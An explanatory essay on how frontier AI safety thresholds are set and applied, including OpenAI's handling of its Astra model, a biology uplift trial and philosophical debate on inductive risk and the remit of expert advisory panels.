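# The scope of expert advisory panels on AI safety thresholds

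## What is decided when an AI safety threshold is set or applied?

AI developers and regulators set safety thresholds to decide in advance when an AI model needs extra care. Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer has to take a specific step: test it further, add safeguards, restrict access, or stop. Most of these thresholds concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and a short list of severe harms that includes biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Setting thresholds takes specialist knowledge, so companies and governments ask experts to help set them and to judge whether a particular model has crossed one. People disagree about how much to ask of those experts. A virologist can estimate how much a model would help someone grow a pathogen, but whether that much help is tolerable is a different kind of question, which expertise in virology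 does not obviously qualify anyone to answer for everyone else.

Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are policies that link each threshold to safeguards and name who decides. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to state the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). The promise did not specify what a threshold should measure. The main candidates are computation, capability and risk.

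### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of computation spent on training. The EU AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Above it, the law classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Developers can count training compute easily and forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief by an industry body, better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than once thought necessary. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter, as would Koessler and colleagues.

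A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers set safeguards or limits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical, for each kind of harm the company tracks. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, posted on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September, reports that further tests showed Astra to be the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the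 company has begun to rewrite the framework, so the 2025 wording may change.

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, combining a probability with a severity of harm, above which an activity is unacceptable. In aviation, for example, the US regulator wants the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies did not appear to have any such limits when Koessler and colleagues looked in 2024. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The newer framework contains only part of a risk threshold. Its definition of systemic risk includes a severity, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but it describes the probability only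 as "foreseeable and material".

Capability thresholds have become the most common type in safety frameworks because developers can test for a capability, whereas nobody can yet estimate the risk with much confidence. But capability is only an indirect measure of risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Whoever sets a capability threshold has also judged, explicitly or not, how much risk is too much, because without that judgment there would be no reason to choose one level of capability over another.

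### The steps of a threshold decision

It helps to take the decision apart. The table uses OpenAI's rules because Astra has recently taken the company through nearly the whole sequence.

| Step | Mainly | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms to track? | Mixed | Harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or beyond remedy |
| How much risk to accept? | Value judgement | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
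| Which capability corresponds to that risk? | Technical | High and Critical levels, based on a threat model for each harm |
| What evidence counts as crossing? | Mixed | Several kinds of evidence; the company has treated "cannot rule out" as a crossing |
| Has this model crossed? | Technical | Astra: not ruled out on 7 August 2026, confirmed on 1 September |
| Do the safeguards suffice? | Mixed | An internal advisory group assesses them and recommends |
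| What to do? | Value judgement | Company leadership decides |

The choice of harms is mixed because it depends on both whether a frontier model could cause a harm and how important that harm is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while its Frontier Governance Framework starts at 50 deaths. No experiment could establish which figure is right, but the figure helps determine which harms are covered. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit that document's definition of severe harm, and "harmful manipulation" is now one of the four risks in the Frontier Governance Framework.

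How much risk to accept is the clearest value judgement of the seven. Scientists can estimate a probability and the cost of lowering it, but they have no scientific method for showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The limits used in other industries support this. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Differences in scope explain some of that range, but hardly all of it. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants at a workshop of the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD agreed that thresholds are full of value judgements, and warned that putting a number on the risk can hide them. In OpenAI's more recent post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam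 Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and explicitly present this as a choice about the kind of world to build.

Once someone has fixed the acceptable risk, finding the matching capability is a difficult technical job. In practice, developers tend to word the threshold in a way that reintroduces the value judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the biological thresholds of six companies and finds that each has much the same core criterion, which is whether the model significantly helps people with little expertise to make a biological weapon. Every company qualifies the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but there is no agreement on how much help any of these words means. The Forum concedes that developers must judge what level of help is acceptable. An expert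 who calls the help significant is therefore judging both how much the model helps and whether that much help is acceptable.

The standard of evidence depends on value judgements as well as data, because tests can either raise false alarms, which delay useful models, or miss dangerous models, which are then released. How many false alarms to tolerate for each miss depends on how bad each would be, a problem philosophers discuss as inductive risk. OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out, which is a reasonable choice in favour of caution but does not follow from data alone. The baseline for comparison is also a choice. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. If the baseline moves and each new model is only slightly better than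 the tools already public, models might never cross the threshold, however dangerous those tools become collectively. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes outdated.

Whether a given model has crossed a threshold is mostly a technical question, provided there is a clear threshold and a rule of evidence. OpenAI ran more evaluations on Astra between 7 August and 1 September and changed its finding, as should be possible with a technical question. Answering it still takes judgement. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a single test is unlikely to settle the matter for biology and says the right combination of tests remains unclear. OpenAI likewise relies on a holistic judgement of all the evidence. Such a judgement may be purely scientific, but an expert who fears the consequences could interpret the same results more pessimistically.

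Testers can measure how often a safeguard such as a filter stops harmful requests, but not whether it does so "sufficiently". OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, OpenAI discloses it publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. That test is partly empirical and partly a view about what a company owes the public when a competitor behaves worse.

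The last step is deciding what to do, which brings in all the other considerations, including benefits to users, cost, competitors and the law. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, it paused the internal activities with Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI itself has to write the standard that determines how far such a partial pause satisfies the rule.

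### Risk thresholds as a guide to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose making the unspoken step explicit. A regulator, or failing that a company, would first set a risk threshold. Analysts would then build a risk model, which traces how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that threshold without added safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, the main basis for decisions about training and release. Companies already do something like the second step, but according to the paper they mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is. This can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may never get access to the model and defences may hold.

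The main advantage of setting a limit before testing is that it makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard. Without one, it could be stricter about one risk than the other without noticing.

Yet the risk threshold should inform the capability threshold without determining it, because risk estimates are so unreliable. There are few past incidents, and the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened. The information needed for an estimate is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. If the estimates strictly determined the capability threshold, whoever produced a conveniently low one would be rewarded. Participants at the OECD workshop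 raised similar doubts about borrowing numerical limits from aviation and nuclear power, though some replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax, if the capability brings substantial benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. A company that wants to keep its threshold can usually find such reasons, so the protection against motivated reasoning holds only if someone else checks them.

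Setting the risk threshold itself means settling three trade-offs, one of which is between harm and benefit. Maritime regulators adopted a ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation, with company revenue as a proxy for benefit. For AI, that proxy would leave out much of the benefit, such as basic scientific advances not reflected in a developer's revenue.

Threshold decisions also involve the cost of reducing risk. Many industries use two risk limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable regardless of the cost of reducing it. Between the limits, an operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the gain. AI developers already face such costs; Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%.

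The third question, about uncertainty, is how large a margin of safety to keep when all the other estimates may be wrong. Some regulators also become stricter as the possible harm grows. The Dutch nuclear limit is a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for one with 100, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely. Keeping expected deaths constant would require it to be only ten times less likely. The extra factor of ten reflects an aversion to large disasters, which a society may or may not share.

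### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain biological attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is 20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002, or about one successful attack in 5,000 years. Now suppose a model multiplies each group's chance of success by some factor, called its uplift, without changing the number of attempts.

If society accepts a yearly risk of 0.001, the capability threshold is a fivefold uplift, because 0.001 ÷ 0.0002 = 5. If it accepts only 0.0004, the threshold is a twofold uplift. A model that triples the attackers' chances would trigger extra safeguards only under the second threshold. Two panels could therefore agree on all the facts and still reach opposite results because they assumed different levels of acceptable risk.

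The threshold also depends on facts, such as how many attempts attackers make. With 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the starting risk is 0.0004, and a limit of 0.001 allows an uplift of only 2.5. But 20 attempts also give a threshold of 2.5 if society accepts a risk of only 0.0005, or if it accepts 0.001 and the panel halves the result because it distrusts the tests. Someone who sees only the threshold cannot tell whether it reflects more frequent attempts, a low tolerance for risk, or doubt about the tests.

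Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether it applies to the total risk or only to the increase that AI causes. For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually cap the increase. If the largest acceptable increase is 0.001, the threshold moves from fivefold to sixfold, since 0.0002 × (6 − 1) = 0.001.

### Panels, evaluators, auditors and boards

Several kinds of body take part in these decisions, and they are easy to confuse. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, and reports the results. An auditor checks a developer's conduct against a rule that the auditor did not write, for example whether the developer ran the tests it promised and applied the safeguards its framework requires. An advisory panel advises on a decision that someone else makes, as the EU's Scientific Panel does for the European AI Office. A decision-making board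 has the authority to approve or refuse, and is accountable for the result.

Real bodies do not always keep to one of these roles. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal advisory panel of company leaders from several departments. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. But the group also makes some decisions itself. It approves the threat models behind the thresholds and has the final word on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a deployment warrants it and they are available. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, and says that these determinations "may be reviewed" with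 the advisory group. Although a blog post does not set the rules, this sounds looser than the 2025 text, under which the group receives a capabilities report on every covered model.

An evaluator can stay close to the technical steps, but a board has to make value judgements because it must choose. An advisory panel could report only that a model gives a threefold uplift, or it could add that threefold is too much. Which it should do depends on its instructions and on whether its members can state the uplift without already assuming part of the judgement about how much is too much.

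## Can the technical questions be separated from the value judgements?

Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1950s, usually with drugs, vaccines and pollutants as examples. The main argument against a clean separation is based on inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. If this argument is right, an expert who announces that a model has crossed a capability threshold has already weighed the harm of being wrong, even if nobody asked for an opinion on that harm.

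### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside the easy versions of the claim. Scientists have moral and political opinions, and values influence which problems they study, but a defender of value-free science can reply that all this happens outside the scientific method. Rudner wanted to show that values enter the method itself. His argument has four steps:

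1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

Someone testing a drug for a poisonous ingredient should be very sure before declaring it safe, much surer than someone inspecting a batch of belt buckles needs to be. The two could rightly reach different conclusions from equally strong evidence. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

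A little arithmetic makes the fourth step exact. Suppose a panel must say whether a model has crossed a threshold, and p is the probability that it has. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with what the right answer would have brought. If the panel says yes, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it says no, its expected loss is p × M. Saying yes is the better choice when

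p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

The probability needed to justify a yes vote is 50% if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and 1/20, or 5%, if a miss is nineteen times as bad. Two panel members could therefore read the same test results, both put the probability at 20%, and still vote differently. The one who thinks the two errors are equally bad would vote no, while the one who thinks a miss is nineteen times as bad would vote yes. A chair who asked only for votes would probably conclude that the experts disagree about the science, even though their probability estimates are the same.

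The rule is an application of the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the option with the higher expected value. Jeffrey (1956) points out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that the criterion depends only on the ratios between the values at stake. People therefore only have to say how many needless delays they would accept to avoid missing one dangerous model, without assigning an absolute value to a pandemic. That is still hard to say, and knowing a lot about virology or computer security doesn't make it much easier.

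### Could experts just report the probability?

Jeffrey accepted most of Rudner's reasoning but rejected the first step. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave decisions to whoever has to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to monkeys. The doctor should demand stronger evidence that the batch is safe, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe once and for all will serve one of them badly, while a scientist who reports a single probability will serve both.

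This approach works well for the two panel members. Each reports a 20% probability, and the decision-maker calculates that this justifies action if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability.

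The regress probably matters less to a panel than to a philosopher, because few decisions will change if the right figure is 22% rather than 20%. A more serious problem for AI panels is that the experts may be unable to defend any particular figure. One may say 5% and another 40%, with neither able to show the other where the mistake is.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) proposes that experts weaken a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves little inductive risk to manage. Experts need not produce a single number. They can give a range, run the analysis under several models or levels of statistical significance and report all the results, say only that an outcome is possible or unlikely, or make the finding conditional on an assumption. The paper's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has formal guidance on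 how its authors should express uncertainty.

Heather Douglas, the philosopher who revived Rudner's argument, had already objected to this defence in a 2009 book that Betz quotes. A statement of uncertainty can itself be inaccurate, and she says that treating this further uncertainty as unimportant is a moral judgement, because it assumes that an error would have no serious consequences. Taken to the limit, this would make almost any statement a moral one, which seems too strong. A more ordinary problem with hedging is that a statement such as "the uplift lies somewhere between none and tenfold" is very hard to get wrong but nearly useless to a regulator whose threshold is twofold. To be useful, the panel has to say something narrower, and then it takes on inductive risk again.

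*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply to Betz, argues on similar practical grounds that even the climate panel cannot avoid "translating" its claims. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but holds that science advisers must still make value judgements for pragmatic reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. An AI panel that can only choose "below High", "High" or "Critical" is in the same position, because it must reduce a range of opinion to one of three categories and the data don't determine how to do so.

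### Choices that come before the result

Jeffrey and Betz are mainly concerned with what experts report at the end of an inquiry, but experts make many other choices before then. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examined these choices in research on dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, and found inductive risk in the choice of method, the reading of the data and the interpretation of the results.

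Experts can disagree even about how to read the data. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, and regulators came to depend on it. Pathologists read the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 for the paper industry, but the tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify some of the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their report.

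When a slide is borderline, pathologists have to lean towards calling it benign, and risk missing a cancer, or towards calling it malignant, and risk reporting one that doesn't exist. Their count then goes into the risk assessment as data, and an official who receives a carefully hedged probability at the end can't see which way they leaned.

Interpreting the study left even more room for judgement. A toxicologist can assume that dioxin does no harm below the lowest dose that visibly harms rats, or that the harm shrinks in proportion to the dose. With 50 rats per group, the study could not have detected a 1% increase in cancer, so it could not show which assumption was correct. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

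Douglas limits the role of values. They may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they never count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless, for example, is no reason to think it is. Values also become irrelevant when the chance of error is tiny, or when an error would harm nobody. Precautions such as blinding help, because pathologists who do not know which rats received dioxin cannot apply a different standard to the dosed ones. In this case, though, they often could tell, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver.

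There are close equivalents in AI testing. Evaluators choose which tests to run, what counts as success and how hard to elicit a capability, meaning how much prompting, tooling and practice to use to get a model's best performance. Light elicitation tends to miss capabilities, while very heavy elicitation may produce false alarms if no real attacker would go to the same trouble. People with a stake in the result can exploit this freedom. The 2023 essay *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* argues that there is almost always a reasonable and sophisticated case for a different method, and that a party with money and connections can usually find a qualified expert to make it.

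Betz's advice to run every reasonable variant works well for choices about analysis, since anyone with the data can redo the statistics, but much less well for choices about design. If the evaluators gave their test subjects four hours of training, no later analysis can show what forty hours would have done. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, concludes that the problem is a powerful criticism of the ideal of value-free science but does not fully refute it. That seems about right for expert panels, which can remove some value judgements from their findings but can only disclose others.

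### Questions that science cannot answer

Some technical questions are hard to settle for reasons unrelated to values. In *Science and Trans-Science*, Weinberg (1972) used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. Many of these are questions of fact. For example, US regulators at the time considered a yearly radiation dose of about 170 millirems acceptable for the public. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Checking this directly at 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

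Rare disasters present the same difficulty. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in 10 million per reactor per year by combining the failure rates of individual parts. They could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor could fail. They would have had to run about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check the estimate directly.

Weinberg distinguished these cases, where the answer would cost too much, from two others. In one, the subject varies too much to predict, as when a president must guess what a particular foreign leader will do. In the other, the question is really about what is valuable. A letter to the journal *Minerva* responding to Weinberg called for a further distinction between questions that science could never answer and questions that it cannot answer yet.

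The probability that an AI model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack is trans-scientific in several of these ways. Such attacks are rare, nobody can list every route to them, and they depend on the decisions of a few unusual people. How well a model performs under the best possible elicitation looks more like a question science cannot answer yet, because testers keep getting better at elicitation.

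Some such questions are factual, so it would be a mistake to pass them all to politicians as value judgements. The yearly number of attempted attacks is a fact, even if nobody can find it out. But a panel that cannot measure it has to assume something, and cautious and relaxed assumptions lead to different thresholds, as they did for dioxin. Weinberg thought that scientists' most important duty here was to say where the science ends, but he noticed how reluctant they were to do it. In the bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side would admit that it could not answer the question.

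### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

Thresholds for biological weapons often depend on how much a model would help people with little training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions across eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

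The preregistered main measure was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Other results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

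Whether the models provided uplift depends on the standard of evidence, even if everyone accepts the data. The table's twofold and fivefold capability thresholds are assumptions, and the probabilities of exceeding them are rough calculations from the published interval. These calculations assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives a figure close to the trial's own 85.5%.

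| Question and standard | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI significantly raise completion of the core tasks? | P = 0.759 | Not shown |
| Does AI help at all? Bar of 95% (F is 19 times M) | 85.5% | Not shown |
| Does AI help at all? Bar of 50% (F equals M) | 85.5% | Yes |
| Is the uplift above twofold? Bar of 50% (F equals M) | About 13% | No |
| Is the uplift above twofold? Bar of 5% (M is 19 times F) | About 13% | Yes, treat it as crossed |
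| Is the uplift above fivefold? Bar of 5% (M is 19 times F) | Far below 1% | No |

Someone who requires 95% confidence before accepting that AI helps people make biological weapons is acting as if a false alarm were nineteen times as bad as a miss. That may be reasonable for journal editors trying to keep false discoveries out of the literature, but it is an odd standard for judging the risk of a biological weapon, and a panel could easily adopt it out of habit.

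The null result was also fairly likely in advance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. If the baseline were 1 in 100,000, as it might be for a real attack, detecting a doubling would take about 2.6 million people in each group, making this the kind of question Weinberg described, which science can pose but can't practically answer.

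A panel that reported only the 85.5%, as Jeffrey would advise, would avoid most of the disagreement in the table, but its report would still depend on the choices made in the trial. Some of these probably make AI look less dangerous than it could be, because participants had only a four-hour introduction to using the models and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn that the result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. Other choices made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks. It isn't obvious that more intensive use would have changed much, because the people who used the models most did no better at cell culture, but the trial could not test what skilled, experienced users would have achieved.

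After the sessions had ended, Hong and colleagues even changed the definition of success, lowering the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure because of practical constraints in the experiment. They did so before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have been favouring one result. Blinding protected the comparison between the groups, but it could not determine how much virus should count as success.

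### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of evidence

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. The company was treating the model as dangerous until the evidence showed otherwise. This reverses the burden of proof in the biology trial, which started from the assumption that AI makes no difference.

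Nobody could meet such a standard if it were taken literally because, as Weinberg noted, no finite experiment can prove that something is completely harmless. Yet OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical, so it must have some probability in mind that it considers small enough to ignore. The announcement does not give one. If "ruled out" means below 5%, the company is treating a miss as nineteen times as bad as a false alarm. If it means below 1%, the ratio is 99, and at 0.1% it is 999. The same wording would describe all of these very different attitudes to risk.

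How low the bar should be also depends on what happens when a model crosses it, just as the vaccine batch could be safe enough for monkeys but not for children. Besides its partial pause, OpenAI added monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent and planned outside tests. Those steps had drawbacks, but the company could undo them within weeks if the alarm proved false. A low bar makes sense when F is that small. Abandoning the model for good would have been a much greater loss, and a 10% chance that it was Critical might not have justified that. A single yes-or-no answer on whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore suits only one level of response.

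OpenAI's 1 September designation of Astra as meeting the Critical threshold depended much less on these value judgements. If further tests raise the probability that a model meets the threshold to, say, 90%, people who require a probability of 5% and people who require 50% will give the same answer. Only someone who thought a false alarm more than nine times as bad as a miss would disagree. Some judgement remained, because the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" without specifying how many or how hardened, so a model that broke into three of them would be a borderline case.

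The September result does not show that the August standard was right. A low bar should produce some false alarms, and one justified alarm is almost no evidence of how many false ones there will be.

### How far the separation goes

Some parts of a threshold decision can be cleanly separated into technical questions and value judgements. It is a fact that four of 77 people completed the tasks, whatever anyone thinks of biological risk. The ratio of M to F is a value judgement that no experiment can determine, and a mathematical formula turns that ratio into a bar. A panel can supply the facts, and someone else can choose the ratio.

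Technical questions can't be separated from value judgements in the design of the tests. Choices about how much training to give, which attackers to imitate and what to assume about things nobody can measure affect the balance of misses and false alarms, but they are too technical for most officials to make. An official can tell a panel to err on the side of caution, but experts will still have to decide what caution means for a particular protocol. They will also have to interpret words such as "significant" until someone replaces them with a number.

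The question of whether a model has crossed a threshold can be separated from value judgements to varying degrees, which the rule can be used to measure. At a probability p, the verdict changes when M/F, the badness of a miss relative to a false alarm, equals (1 − p)/p. At a probability of 0.5% that ratio is 199, so people who think a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm and people who think it is a hundred times as bad can agree that the model has not crossed, and the question is technical for practical purposes. At 20% the ratio is 4, and the same people would give opposite answers. If the panel can't narrow the probability beyond a range of 5% to 40%, the ratio could be anywhere from 19 to 1.5, and a bare yes or no from its members may depend as much on how they feel about delay and disaster as on what they know about the model.

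## Should an advisory panel keep to the technical questions?

Most arguments for keeping a panel to technical questions concern who has the right to decide and whom the public will trust. People can make these arguments without believing that facts and values separate cleanly. Opponents reply that someone must still make the value judgements when the panel's remit is narrow, and that this is often someone with less right to make them than the panel.

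### The case for a technical remit

In 1983 a committee of the US National Academies published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators know as the Red Book. The committee asked agencies to maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between estimating a risk (risk assessment) and deciding what to do about it (risk management). It warned that if cost or politics seemed to influence an assessment, even if the scientists had behaved perfectly, people inside and outside the agency might stop trusting it, and the final decision might also lose legitimacy.

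The committee rejected a proposal to move risk assessment out of the agencies. Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that putting assessors in a separate office protected them from influence. Assessors need to know which options officials are considering, because people's exposure to a chemical depends on the option, and officials need to hear from assessors how weak the evidence is. The committee thought the basic problem was that scientists knew too little about the hazards, which reorganisation would not fix.

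The committee accepted that an assessment would involve some policy, since assessors must choose assumptions where the data run out. It wanted them to follow general guidelines and record their choices, without letting the particular decision at hand influence them. In AI testing, an evaluator could assume highly skilled attackers if following a standing guideline, but could not assume clumsy ones just because the company had already announced a launch date. This rule is more modest than requiring experts to deal only in facts, and it withstands most of the philosophical objections. However, someone still has to write the guidelines, and how cautious they are will affect every later case.

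Another argument for a technical remit is that experts have no democratic mandate to decide what risks other people should bear. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) apply this argument to military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. He regarded experts in decision-making positions as a sign of autocracy. One of his examples compares one person disabled for a year with 365 people disabled for a day each. The total number of days is the same, but many people would consider the first case worse, and engineering cannot show whether they are right.

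Starr did not quite follow his own rule. As Khlaaf and Myers West mention, he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, because people normally accept risks of that size in everyday life. Their acceptance is a fact about behaviour, but Starr made a value judgement when he treated a risk people run in their own routines as a fair measure for one that a power company imposes on them.

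The argument from mandate counts against letting experts decide, but less clearly against letting them advise. Doctors often say what they would do in a patient's place, and the patient can still refuse. Much depends on how easy it is to refuse. The Red Book committee wanted panel reviews to be non-binding, since agencies must answer for their own actions, but it expected that serious criticism would make any agency at least reconsider. An official who allows a release against a panel's advice takes the blame if the release goes badly, while one who follows bad advice has an excuse. A prestigious panel's opinion on acceptable risk is therefore harder to refuse than the word "advisory" suggests.

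One argument for keeping to technical questions is that experts who recommend policies lose credibility, because their findings look like advocacy. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* presents both this concern and the opposing one, that scientists who think inaction endangers society may feel obliged to say what should follow from their results. AI researchers face the same choice. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal addressed to a major AI research conference, says that a sizable part of that community probably wants to stay out of policy. It responds that researchers already form scientific consensus at the conference and already submit work on AI policy. But it limits the proposal to topics that depend heavily on scientific expertise, which is a large concession to researchers who want to stay out of policy.

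The Red Book committee relied on experience rather than measurement to judge how much advocacy damages credibility, although the question is empirical. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relation between science and government at Harvard, doubts that a show of neutrality would restore credibility. She argues that insisting on the superior authority of science will not restore trust, and recommends including more people in framing the questions, listening to dissenters and admitting where the science falls short.

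### The case for a wider remit

The classic study on this side is Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), about the scientists who advise US regulators. In Jasanoff's own summary, a key insight is that advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy as they give and take advice, rather than starting with one fixed in advance.

*Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992), a history of the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. The agency had to decide which effects of lead pollution were "adverse". Industry argued that only clearly harmful effects should count. In 1980 a court rejected this argument and ruled that the agency did not need a medical consensus. If the court had treated "adverse" as a purely medical term, disagreement among doctors could have kept the agency from acting.

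The word "significant" in an AI company's threshold is open to the same dispute. A developer can call its meaning a matter for management to keep its own discretion, or a technical question so that it can cite its experts if criticized. In another paper, Jasanoff observes that scientists, officials and interest groups all use such labels to claim the right to interpret the science.

A negotiated boundary can still be useful, and this history doesn't show that panels should advise on acceptable risk. But it does undermine the idea that a list of technical questions already exists to be handed to a panel. Someone has to write that list, which gives them some power over the result.

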